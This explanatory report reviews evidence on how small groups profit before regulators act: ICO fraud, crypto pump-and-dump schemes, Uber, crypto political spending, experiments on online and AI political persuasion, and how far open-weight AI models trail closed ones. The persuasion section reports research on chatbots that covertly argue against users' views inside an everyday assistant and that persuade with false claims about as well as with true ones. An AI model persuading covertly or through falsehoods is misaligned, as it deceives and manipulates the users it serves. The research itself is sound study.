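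The totals differ partly because the listing websites disagreed about individual sales. Five of them reported how much a project called Blocklancer had raised, and their figures ranged from $258,850 to $10 million. In *ICO Success and Post-ICO Performance* (2020), Lyandres and the same two colleagues compared 11 listing websites and, when the sites disagreed, gave more weight to those that were usually closest to the consensus. Their total for 2016 to 2019 was $35 billion.

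Most of the money from token sales came in after July 2017, when the SEC warned that such sales could fall under securities law. The market was busiest from September 2017 to June 2018, when over 100 projects a month raised money, for a total of almost $20 billion. The final peak, in June 2018, is exaggerated because the data count all $4.2 billion from the EOS project's year-long sale in that month, when the sale ended. That is about 70% of the month's total.

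The sellers were mostly small groups. Roosenboom and colleagues studied 630 offerings from August 2015 to December 2017 and found a median team size of eight. Half of the offerings raised less than $2 million and a quarter raised no more than $50,000, but the average was $9.6 million because a few raised far more. Momtaz found the same pattern, with a median of $5.8 million and an average of $15.1 million. Twenty offerings took in 37% of the money raised in 2017.

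Of the 5,376 completed offerings that Lyandres and colleagues studied, only 2,442 (45%) raised any money, and 1,007 (19%) led to a token that people could trade on an exchange.

It is unclear whether a larger team helped. Roosenboom et al. and Lyandres et al. found that larger teams raised more, but *The ICO Phenomenon and Its Relationships with Ethereum Smart Contract Environment* (2018), which covers 1,388 offerings, reports no relation between team size and success. The headcounts came largely from the projects' own profiles, some of which were false. The people behind an offering called Benebit used photographs of staff at a British school to represent their team, raised $2.7 million and disappeared.

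Most sellers had enough time to prepare a sale, complete it and list the token before the opportunity closed. By Momtaz's count, the median project took 312 days to prepare its sale. The sale typically lasted about a month, and listing the token on an exchange took another six weeks. At that pace, a group that had its idea on the day of the SEC's warning would have finished selling in early July 2018. Phua, Sang and colleagues report in *Trust, but verify* that the SEC had acted against 68 ICOs and other crypto offerings by January 2021. That is under 1% of the more than 7,400 offerings attempted between 2016 and 2019, though many of those were outside the SEC's reach.

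### Failure, fraud and what the founders kept

Most tokens did badly. In November 2019, Roosenboom and colleagues checked on the projects that had raised more than $50,000. Among those whose tokens had reached a major price-tracking site, 59% had lost over 90% of the original price or disappeared from the site, which is roughly what a buyer would call failure. Momtaz used a stricter definition that is closer to the death of the project, removal from every major exchange, and found that 12.9% of tokens had failed.

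Founders could profit even when buyers lost most of their money. The median team kept 40% of its tokens. Suppose a team sells the other 60% for $2 million, which values its own tokens at $1.3 million. If the price then falls by 90%, the buyers' tokens are worth $200,000 and the team's are worth $133,000, but the team also has the buyers' $2 million. About 85% of projects accepted payment in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and some teams lost most of their proceeds when ether fell by more than 90% between January and December 2018. A team that converted its ether into dollars at once kept ten times as much as one that held it through the fall.

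Estimates of fraud vary even more than estimates of the money raised. Press reports linked 274 of 1,393 offerings held between September 2016 and July 2018, about one in five, to suspected or confirmed fraud. On average, these offerings raised almost four times as much as the others. In some cases, the founders were themselves victims of hackers who had changed the payment address or sent false emails to customers. *The future of raising finance*, a peer-reviewed review of ICO fraud, estimates that fraud took 10% of ICO funds.

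Phua and colleagues tried to include frauds that nobody had reported. They saved the details five listing websites gave for 5,935 offerings at the time of sale and looked for contradictions, such as different closing dates for the same offering. Offerings with at least one contradiction had more than three times the odds of being known scams. They suggest that careful investors notice the contradictions and leave, so the fraudster doesn't waste time on their questions.

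They then used a statistical model that treats committing a fraud and getting caught as separate events, and estimated that 40% of the offerings were scams, with losses of $12 billion. In a later version, *The economics of financial scams* (2023), the estimated share rose to almost half, while the estimated losses fell to just over $6 billion. The loss estimate depends heavily on the model, so neither dollar figure deserves much weight.

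Phua and colleagues also found that advisers who had worked on offerings with contradictory listings later got more work. An adviser could therefore keep an advantage even after all of those projects had failed, and data on projects alone would not show it.

### Missing failures

The main weakness of all this evidence is that failed projects are harder to find than successful ones, because founders who gave up often deleted their websites and accounts. Roosenboom and colleagues had to drop 52 of their original 682 offerings, mostly for this reason. If all 52 raised nothing, the average amount raised falls only from $9.6 million to $8.8 million. But their list came mainly from one website, ICObench, which Lyandres and colleagues found covered about half of all offerings, so the number of missing failures could be much larger than 52.

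Studies of token prices have a worse problem, because they can include only the 19% of completed offerings that reached an exchange. Some successes are also missing, because a fraudster who takes the money and deletes the website leaves much the same trace as an honest founder who raised nothing. No data set includes people who spent months preparing a sale and never opened it.

### Manipulating prices

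Other small groups made money by trading. The best-documented early case is the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox. Federal agents seized its American account in 2013, and after the exchange collapsed, someone leaked its internal trading records. Gandal, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) used these records in *Price Manipulation in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* to identify accounts with unusual trading patterns. One paid no transaction fees, and its recorded prices did not match the market. Another set of accounts bought bitcoin steadily and never sold any. Together, the suspicious accounts acquired about 600,000 bitcoins, then worth $188 million, apparently without paying real money for them.

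Bitcoin's price rose an average of 4% on days when these accounts traded and fell slightly on other days. Gandal and colleagues concluded that the trading probably caused the rise from about $150 to over $1,000 in late 2013. A trader who buys only when prices are already rising would produce a similar pattern, but the price also rose on other exchanges, and the result held up in many checks.

The manipulator does not seem to have kept much. Mark Karpelès, who ran Mt. Gox, later admitted in a Tokyo court that the exchange had operated one of the trading programs. Mt. Gox went bankrupt in February 2014 with hundreds of thousands of its customers' bitcoins missing. The gains went to people who happened to own bitcoin, sold near the top and withdrew their money from the exchange in time.

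*Pump-and-dump* groups are smaller and more deliberate. The organisers quietly buy an obscure token and tell thousands of followers on a messaging app to be ready at a certain time. They then announce the token's name, the followers rush to buy it, and the organisers sell to them within minutes. Dhawan and Putniņš, in *A New Wolf in Town?*, matched 355 such announcements with trading data from two exchanges. Prices rose by 65% on average, and the organisers made about $6 million in total, or roughly $17,000 each time. Most of this came from their followers, who could expect to lose money. Some joined to gamble, and others thought they would sell faster than the rest.

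This return is poor compared with that of a typical ICO, but organisers need only a chat channel and some tokens to run a pump, and they can repeat it the next week. Exchanges could also respond without waiting for a new law. Bittrex, a large exchange, banned pumps in November 2017. In *Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Schemes*, Li, Shin and Wang compared tokens on Bittrex with those on an exchange that had no ban, and found that the ban improved prices and made the tokens easier to trade.

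### Block.one and Telegram

Figures from court settlements are more reliable than those from listing websites, but they cover only the few sellers the authorities pursued. Two of the largest settlements had opposite outcomes.

Block.one, the young company behind EOS, sold 900 million tokens between June 2017 and June 2018, continuing for almost a year after the SEC's warning. The sale raised $4 billion according to Baker McKenzie's *Block.one to pay $27.5 million to settle class action lawsuit* (2021), $4.1 billion according to The Block's *Block.one agrees to pay $24M penalty for unregistered EOS ICO* (2019), and $4.2 billion according to Lyandres and colleagues' data. In September 2019 the SEC announced a $24 million penalty for selling unregistered securities, with no refund to buyers (SEC, 2019).

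Telegram, the messaging company, began selling tokens called Grams in January 2018 to fund its own blockchain. It had raised more than $1.7 billion by October 2019, when the SEC sued to stop it from delivering the tokens. A judge barred delivery in March 2020, and Telegram settled that June on the terms given in the SEC's *Telegram to Return $1.2 Billion to Investors and Pay $18.5 Million Penalty* (2020).

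| | Block.one | Telegram |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $4.1 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Buyers | The general public | 171 initial buyers |
| Tokens when the SEC acted | Delivered and trading | Not yet delivered |
| Penalty, as a share of the sum raised | $24 million (0.6%) | $18.5 million (1.1%) |
| Refund, as a share of the sum raised | None | $1.224 billion (72%) |
| Remainder, before expenses | $4.08 billion (99.4%) | $0.46 billion (27%) |

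Telegram kept less than the remainder, because the $1.224 billion excluded money it had already returned, as Freshfields' *SEC reaches $1.2bn settlement* explains, and because it had spent much of the rest on development. Block.one agreed in 2021 to pay its buyers $27.5 million, which would have raised its total payments to only 1.3% of the proceeds, but a federal judge refused to approve the settlement.

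The penalties were similar, so the refund accounts for almost the whole difference. The most likely reason is timing. Telegram's buyers were still waiting for their tokens, the company knew who they were, and a court could stop the transaction and return the money. EOS tokens had already changed hands many times, and some of the first buyers had sold at a profit, so it would have been hard to decide whom to repay. Munchee, the restaurant-review company, also fits this explanation, since it had not delivered its tokens when it refunded its buyers.

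The cases may also have ended differently because Block.one settled early, whereas Telegram fought and lost an important ruling. The SEC noted that only part of Block.one's money came from Americans, but Telegram had also sold tokens around the world. Whatever the reason, a founder comparing the two cases would conclude that it is better to deliver the tokens before the regulator acts.

Block.one started as a small group, but by the time its sale ended, it had raised more than twice the SEC's annual budget.

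### Taxi medallions

The clearest market record in ride-hailing is of the incumbents' losses. A taxi *medallion* is a tradable licence to run one cab. New York has capped the number of medallions since 1937 and now has 13,437, so a medallion's price reflects what buyers think protection from competition is worth. Anil and Ellison (2022), in *Regulatory Distortion*, plotted medallion prices in several large American cities and marked when Uber and Lyft entered each one. Soon after Uber arrived, prices levelled off, and they later collapsed. The number of sales often dropped first, perhaps because nobody was sure what a medallion was worth any more.

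In New York, a taxi medallion cost more than $1 million in 2014 and less than $200,000 in 2018. If every medallion lost $800,000 in value, the total loss was about $10.7 billion.

These charts compare each city with its own past, so they can't show how much of the fall Uber and Lyft caused. Lenders offering large loans on easy terms had pushed New York's medallion prices up about fivefold since 2002, while drivers' incomes had barely grown, and that bubble might have burst anyway. Comparing these cities with ones Uber had not yet entered would help, but medallion prices depend on expectations, so an investor in Miami could lower an offer after reading about San Francisco.

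In their main study, Anil and Ellison collected the taxi regulations of 250 cities and towns as of about 2015 and examined which of those places Uber had entered by July 2015, and when. They assumed that Uber went first where it expected the most profit. Uber entered significantly earlier where the rules kept new taxis out, for instance by making applicants prove a public need for them. Safety rules made no measurable difference to when it entered.

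This suggests that Uber's advantage came from competing in protected markets rather than from avoiding the cost of safety checks. Uber did leave Austin over fingerprinting, but that rule applied to Uber itself, while Anil and Ellison studied taxi rules, which Uber mostly ignored.

### Uber and Sidecar

Passengers captured some of what medallion owners lost, through cheaper and quicker rides, and Uber spent heavily to attract riders. Uber lost more than $30 billion before its first annual operating profit in 2023. Its founders and early investors could make money sooner by selling shares. Travis Kalanick, who had resigned as chief executive in 2017, sold more than $2.5 billion of shares at the end of 2019, a year in which Uber lost $8.5 billion. A company's accounts can therefore show a loss even after its founders have secured lasting gains.

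Sidecar had the same opportunity and the same kind of California permit but kept almost nothing. It raised about $35 million in total, while Uber raised $258 million in August 2013 alone, at a valuation of about $3.5 billion, a month before California adopted its rules. After closing, Sidecar sold its assets to General Motors and later sued Uber, alleging that Uber had priced rides below cost to drive it out of business.

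The law treated the two companies much alike, so the length of the window can't explain why Uber won. Money is the more obvious explanation, although Uber may also have had better software or managers, which may be why investors backed it.

Uber's success is also limited evidence of what small groups can do before the law responds. In 2010 Uber was a few people with little more than $1 million from investors. By July 2014, when UberPop reached Amsterdam, the company had just raised another $1.2 billion at a valuation of about $17 billion. Only its first two or three years are good evidence about a small group, and most of its gains came later.

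### From market gains to political money

Some of the crypto companies that grew during the window later spent part of their money on elections, mainly through Fairshake. Fairshake is a network of *super PACs*, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns but may not coordinate with candidates. It had $193 million in cash in January 2026, according to *Landmark crypto bill clears Senate hurdle but Democrats withhold support* (Schwartz, 2026). That included nearly $75 million in new contributions from Coinbase, Ripple (the company that paid a $700,000 penalty in 2015) and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

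Fairshake and its two affiliates spent $154.5 million on the 2026 midterm elections, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the crypto industry as a whole spent more than $170 million of the roughly $260 million it had collected. Both figures come from a database White runs, but *Who is spending to shape crypto regulation?* (PaidForPolitics, 2026), a separate tally of official filings, gives a similar total of $168.1 million up to 11 November.

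A Fairshake spokesman said that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White, a prominent critic of the industry, separated the races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of its money went to losing candidates. The 74 easy wins are almost no evidence of its influence, since those candidates would probably have won anyway. The 10 wins in competitive races are also hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many of those races its candidates would have won without its money.

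Ohio's Senate races show why a single election result is weak evidence of what political spending achieves. In 2024 crypto groups spent about $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry. He lost, and Fairshake, one of the groups, took credit. In 2026 they spent $64 million to keep him from returning, and he won. National swings towards the Republicans in 2024 and the Democrats by 2026 may explain these results better than anything the industry did.

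Political money can also work without changing an election, if legislators fear becoming the next target. White argues that much of Fairshake's power in Congress came from this fear. The industry got its stablecoin law in 2025, after its successes in 2024, but failed to get the wider bill through the Senate in September 2026, when Fairshake's reputation for winning was still largely intact.

By then, the main donors were no longer small groups. A team of eight that sold tokens in 2017 and stayed small could not have paid for a campaign like this, though it may still benefit from one. In August 2026, the SEC proposed an exemption for start-ups raising up to $5 million, more than twice the size of the median ICO in Roosenboom and colleagues' sample.

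## Experiments on whether cheap political persuasion works

The crypto companies that spent heavily on Ohio's Senate races were already rich. Online posts and advertisements cost far less, so they might give a small group political influence before it has grown. American disclosure rules for short online advertisements stayed unclear until 2023, which made it easier for buyers to hide who they were.

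Small groups gained influence this way only if their messages persuaded people as well as reaching them. *Reach* is the number of people who receive a message, and *persuasion* is the change it causes in what they believe or do. Platforms count reach automatically, but to measure persuasion, researchers have to estimate what the same people would have believed or done without the message.

### The Internet Research Agency

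The best-known case of cheap online influence is the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company whose staff posed as Americans on social media during the 2016 presidential campaign. Stamos (2017), then Facebook's chief security officer, reported that about 470 fake accounts and pages spent roughly $100,000 on some 3,000 advertisements between June 2015 and May 2017, or about $33 per advertisement.

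Most of the agency's output was unpaid. The data researchers analysed for the Senate included 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets, according to BuzzFeed News' *Russia's "Propaganda War" On US Social Media Is Ongoing, New Reports Say*. Users engaged with the material 77 million times on Facebook and 187 million times on Instagram. Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian content over two years.

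The operation cost far more than its advertising. According to the Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, the agency employed hundreds of people and had separate departments for graphics, search-engine optimisation and finance. More than 80 employees were working on the American project in July 2016. CyberScoop's *Indictments reveal how Russia’s 2016 election information warfare worked* reported that the indictment put the agency's monthly budget above $1.25 million. Two years of Facebook advertising cost less than a tenth of that, though the budget also covered work aimed at audiences in Russia and elsewhere.

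Yevgeniy Prigozhin, a businessman whose companies held Russian government contracts, funded the agency, and the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Senate Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan Report on Russia's Use of Social Media* (2019) calls it "Kremlin-backed". It is a doubtful example of a small group, since its staff had a rich patron and did not need to earn anything. Three people with $100,000 could have bought the same advertisements but could not have written all the posts. The agency is more useful as a generous test of the method, because if a group with this much staff and money failed to persuade people, a smaller one using the same methods would probably have failed too.

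### Who saw the Russian tweets

The best evidence on whether the agency persuaded anyone comes from Twitter. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,496 Americans who had shared their Twitter account names and answered surveys in April and October 2016. After the election, the polling company asked them how they had voted. The researchers collected every post from the accounts these people followed, about 1.2 billion posts, and picked out those from accounts Twitter had identified as Russian.

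About 63% of the sample had at least one Russian post in their feeds during the eight months before the election, which suggests that the posts reached some 32 million American users. But 1% of the sample, or about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the agency was mostly reaching people who already favoured Donald Trump. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

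Eady and colleagues then compared each person's answers before and after the campaign. People with more Russian posts in their feeds did not move towards Trump's positions on eight issues, and they did not come to see the candidates as further apart. They also did not become more likely to vote for Trump. The estimated effect on his vote was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

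If people in Wisconsin responded much like the national sample, the study makes it unlikely that Russian tweets decided the state, which Trump won by 0.77 points. The top of that interval is 0.78 points of vote share, or about 1.6 points of margin, because a voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes. But only about 21% of American adults used Twitter, so the effect on the margin across the whole electorate would be roughly 0.3 points.

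The study could have missed several kinds of influence. It was observational, and people who follow accounts that share Russian posts may differ from others in ways that also affect their opinions. The researchers knew which posts appeared in a feed but not which ones the user read. So few people were heavily exposed that the estimates are a poor guide to how the same material would have affected undecided voters. The study also excludes the theft and publication of Democratic emails, as well as posts on Facebook and Instagram, where the agency was very active. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect indirectly, by convincing Americans that it had worked and so damaging their trust in the election.

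### Field experiments on digital advertising

Experiments avoid the problem of who chooses to follow whom, because researchers decide at random who receives the messages. The largest began in February 2020, when Acronym, a left-leaning American non-profit, randomly chose a group of voters who would see none of its advertisements. It then spent $8.9 million over eight months trying to persuade people in five closely contested states to vote for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) compared voting records for 1.7 million people in the target group with those for 288,000 in the group set aside. People in the target group whom the platforms could identify received an average of 754 advertisements each.

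The campaign had no statistically significant effect on overall turnout (−0.06 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −0.30 to 0.17). It raised turnout by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The 0.7-point difference was barely statistically significant (confidence interval 0 to 1.4). Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025), in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*, reproduced these results from the original data and found larger effects with a different statistical method.

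Acronym spent about $2.70 for each of the 3.3 million voters it targeted, so $100,000 would cover about 37,000 people. If half of them favored each side and they responded as Acronym's audience did, the buyer's side would gain about 130 votes. This rough estimate leaves out anyone who changed sides, because the researchers could see who had voted but not for whom. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that Russia's Facebook advertisements could not plausibly have changed turnout enough to affect the 2016 result.

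*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, in which Meta replaced all political advertisements in the feeds of randomly chosen users with other advertisements during the six weeks before the 2020 election. For other users, Meta removed only the political advertisements that campaigns had aimed at particular lists of people. The sample was 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Meta could not block publication of the results.

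Facebook users who kept their political advertisements saw an average of 23 a week. Most came from the party they already supported. Of the presidential advertisements, 46% asked for donations and 26% tried to persuade. Removing political advertisements made no detectable difference to political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or votes. The 95% confidence intervals exclude effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations on knowledge and polarisation, 0.024 standard deviations on opinions of Trump, and about 0.7 percentage points on turnout.

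The results for votes are less precise. Allcott and colleagues could not rule out that $1,000 of extra advertising brought a party as many as 30 net votes, whereas an earlier study estimated about 6 for television. At that upper limit, $100,000 would bring in 3,000 net votes, which could decide a close local election, but the true effect may be zero. Both experiments took place during a presidential race in which most people had already made up their minds. Advertisements may work better in little-known contests, which are also the ones a small group could best afford to enter.

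*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* argues that average effects can hide larger ones among the people a campaign targets. Acronym's results partly support this, because its near-zero average combined a small gain on one side with a small loss on the other. However, *Null effects of social media ads on voter registration* (2024) describes three campaigns in Britain, run by two advocacy organisations and a team of researchers, that tried to get under-registered groups to register to vote. Many people saw the advertisements and engaged with them, but none of the campaigns increased registration.

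### Cambridge Analytica

People who sell persuasion have good reason to exaggerate how well it works. Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked for Trump's 2016 campaign, became notorious in 2018 for using data from millions of Facebook profiles, and its leaders had boasted of their ability to influence voters. After a long investigation, Britain's data-protection regulator told Parliament in a letter that the company had bought large amounts of commercially available data, mostly about American voters, and built its models mainly with "off the shelf" tools (ICO, 2020). The company's own staff were worried about their leaders' public claims about its impact, according to the passage quoted in *UK Information Commissioner confirms Cambridge Analytica was a storm in a teacup*.

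A small firm can therefore profit from a reputation for influence even if it has little. Its clients usually cannot tell how much influence it has, because they see the election result but not what would have happened without the firm.

### AI against champion debaters and canvassers

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can answer objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how much difference this makes in four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Their partner was either a human or one of several leading AI models, and they were not told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to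 politics.

The debaters included four world champions, chose the topics themselves, prepared for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The table gives effects in points on the 100-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
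|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 of those debaters, after practising against the AI | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

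The AI's main advantage was how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, from −1.7 to 1.6), and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, those who made more claims persuaded more, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up, so a dishonest group would lose little by lying.

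Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A group that wants to win a vote would therefore do best to hold its conversations shortly before the vote.

Cheap AI persuasion appeals to small groups because they can rent a better persuader than any they could hire. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals, but could also strengthen the companies and governments that already spend the most on influencing people. The experiments do not show which is more likely, because every participant had agreed to take part and was paid.

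### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views while they used it for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search and voice input, like commercial ones, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about universal basic income.

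| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

Eady and colleagues could not have detected an effect as small as the covert one. For most of the opinions they studied, they could rule out only effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

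The result was weak partly because the subject seldom came up. Velez and colleagues had chosen basic income because it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. But after five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the assistant mention it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 40% of the covert group had still seen no mention of basic income.

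Rarity explains only part of this. Among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations (0.000 to 0.136), less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People who received more of them were no more persuaded. The covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a real discussion.

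The comparison also favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas some of the covert remarks were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had given the assistant a chance to make a covert remark in the day before that survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations. These people may differ from the others in other ways, but the figure suggests that the gap is partly due to the covert remarks' effect fading over time.

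Users in the covert group also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they did not use it any less during the experiment. This kind of covert persuasion is open only to someone who controls an assistant that many people already use. A three-person group could put hidden instructions into its own chatbot, but it would first have to persuade people to switch to it.

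### Getting people to talk

The open conversation is the more realistic option for a small group, but the experiments don't test how a group would get people to have one. The effect of a persuasion campaign is roughly the number of people it contacts, times the share who agree to talk, times the effect of each conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of each conversation very carefully, but they paid people to take part, so their results don't show how many people a small group could reach or what share would agree to talk without payment.

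Suppose a group messages 100,000 strangers and 1% of them have a full conversation with its chatbot. If each conversation is as effective as the open one about basic income, 210 of these 1,000 change sides. Making the chatbot 50% more persuasive would add 105 people, but raising the share who talk from 1% to 3% would add 420. If the effect faded as much as it did among Hackenburg and colleagues' participants, about 30 of the original 210 would still be on their new side after several months.

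AI does remove the cost of labour. A thousand 14-minute conversations take 233 hours, which would cost about £33,000 at the canvassers' rate of £140 an hour. A chatbot could hold them all in the same afternoon for very little money. But nothing in these experiments suggests that using AI would make strangers more willing to reply, and large numbers of automated messages might make them less willing. People also rarely raise politics with the assistants they already use. In one week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. A group could instead use messages that need no reply, such as the 2024 robocall with a cloned voice, but it would lose the back-and-forth that chatbots are good at.

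Fundraising may suit a small group better than changing votes. In the last of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. A charity would still have the money from the first conversation, but a campaigner would gain nothing if listeners changed their minds back before election day. However, giving away some of an unexpected pound is easier than giving one's own money, so the experiment does not show how much a small charity could raise from people it had to find for itself.

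## Measurements of how fast AI capabilities reach small groups

When an AI company sells a capability to anyone with a credit card, small groups get access almost as soon as it goes on sale. A three-person charity, for example, can rent a persuasive chatbot on the same terms as a political party. If the model is *closed*, meaning that it runs only through services its developer controls, the developer can watch for misuse, ban a customer or hold back its strongest model. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download and run. Once the files are public, the developer can no longer withdraw them or see how people use them.

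To estimate how fast unrestricted AI spreads, researchers measure how far the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. Their estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from about three months to a year, and much of that variation comes from differences in method.

### How test scores become months

A *benchmark* is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index can be used to measure the difference in points between the best open and closed models on a given day, or how long ago the best closed model had the score that the best open model has now.

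For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That was above the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months before Kimi K2.6, in November 2025. The scores are uncertain, however. Kimi K2.6's range is 148.4 to 159.3, so it may have been as good as Gemini 3 Pro or better.

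Epoch AI made this comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. If the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, Epoch counted it as having caught up. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model's own score had to be higher than the closed model's.

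The 5% rule is generous because it counts an open model as level even if it loses 94 of 100 recalculations. The gap in points, which averaged 8 (90% interval 7 to 11), suggests a longer lag. The best closed models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's trend line, and at that rate they take about seven months to gain 8 points. Four months is probably closer to the shortest lag the scores allow than to the most likely one.

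In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated the average lag since January 2023 at 3.5 months, usually rounded to three, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The lag varied widely over that period. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. The two estimates don't show that the lag grew, because the method changed between them and the later estimate of four months is well inside the earlier interval.

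Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For closed models this length doubles every 5.5 months, and Mozilla puts open models about 4.4 months behind. That lag is 0.8 of a doubling, so the best closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times (2^0.8) as long as the best open models can.

In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a linear trend in open models' lag on one popular index and found that it would reach zero on that date. Dborin didn't take the prediction very seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The best American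 open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a group that will not use a Chinese model waits almost twice as long.

### Models that run on one graphics card

Downloading a model is free, but running it takes hardware. Kimi K2, a predecessor of the Kimi models above, has about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 1,000 gigabytes, roughly 30 times the memory of the best gaming graphics card. A group can rent servers instead, but it then depends on a supplier again.

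In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a single NVIDIA RTX 5090, a gaming card then priced under $2,500, matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. On a set of graduate-level science questions, for instance, a 32-billion-parameter model that LG released in July 2025 scored 74%, one point below what OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December. Epoch AI warned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. The estimate is now 16 months old, and both small and closed models have improved greatly since.

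### Cyber capabilities

The estimates agree better for hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. AISI also tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. It got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The lag was therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

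Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 on the successor, GLM-5.3, using a version of its index that Epoch AI had built from about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Lyptus Research estimated the lag at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. The tests differ too much to show whether the lag is shrinking, but about half a year is a fair summary.

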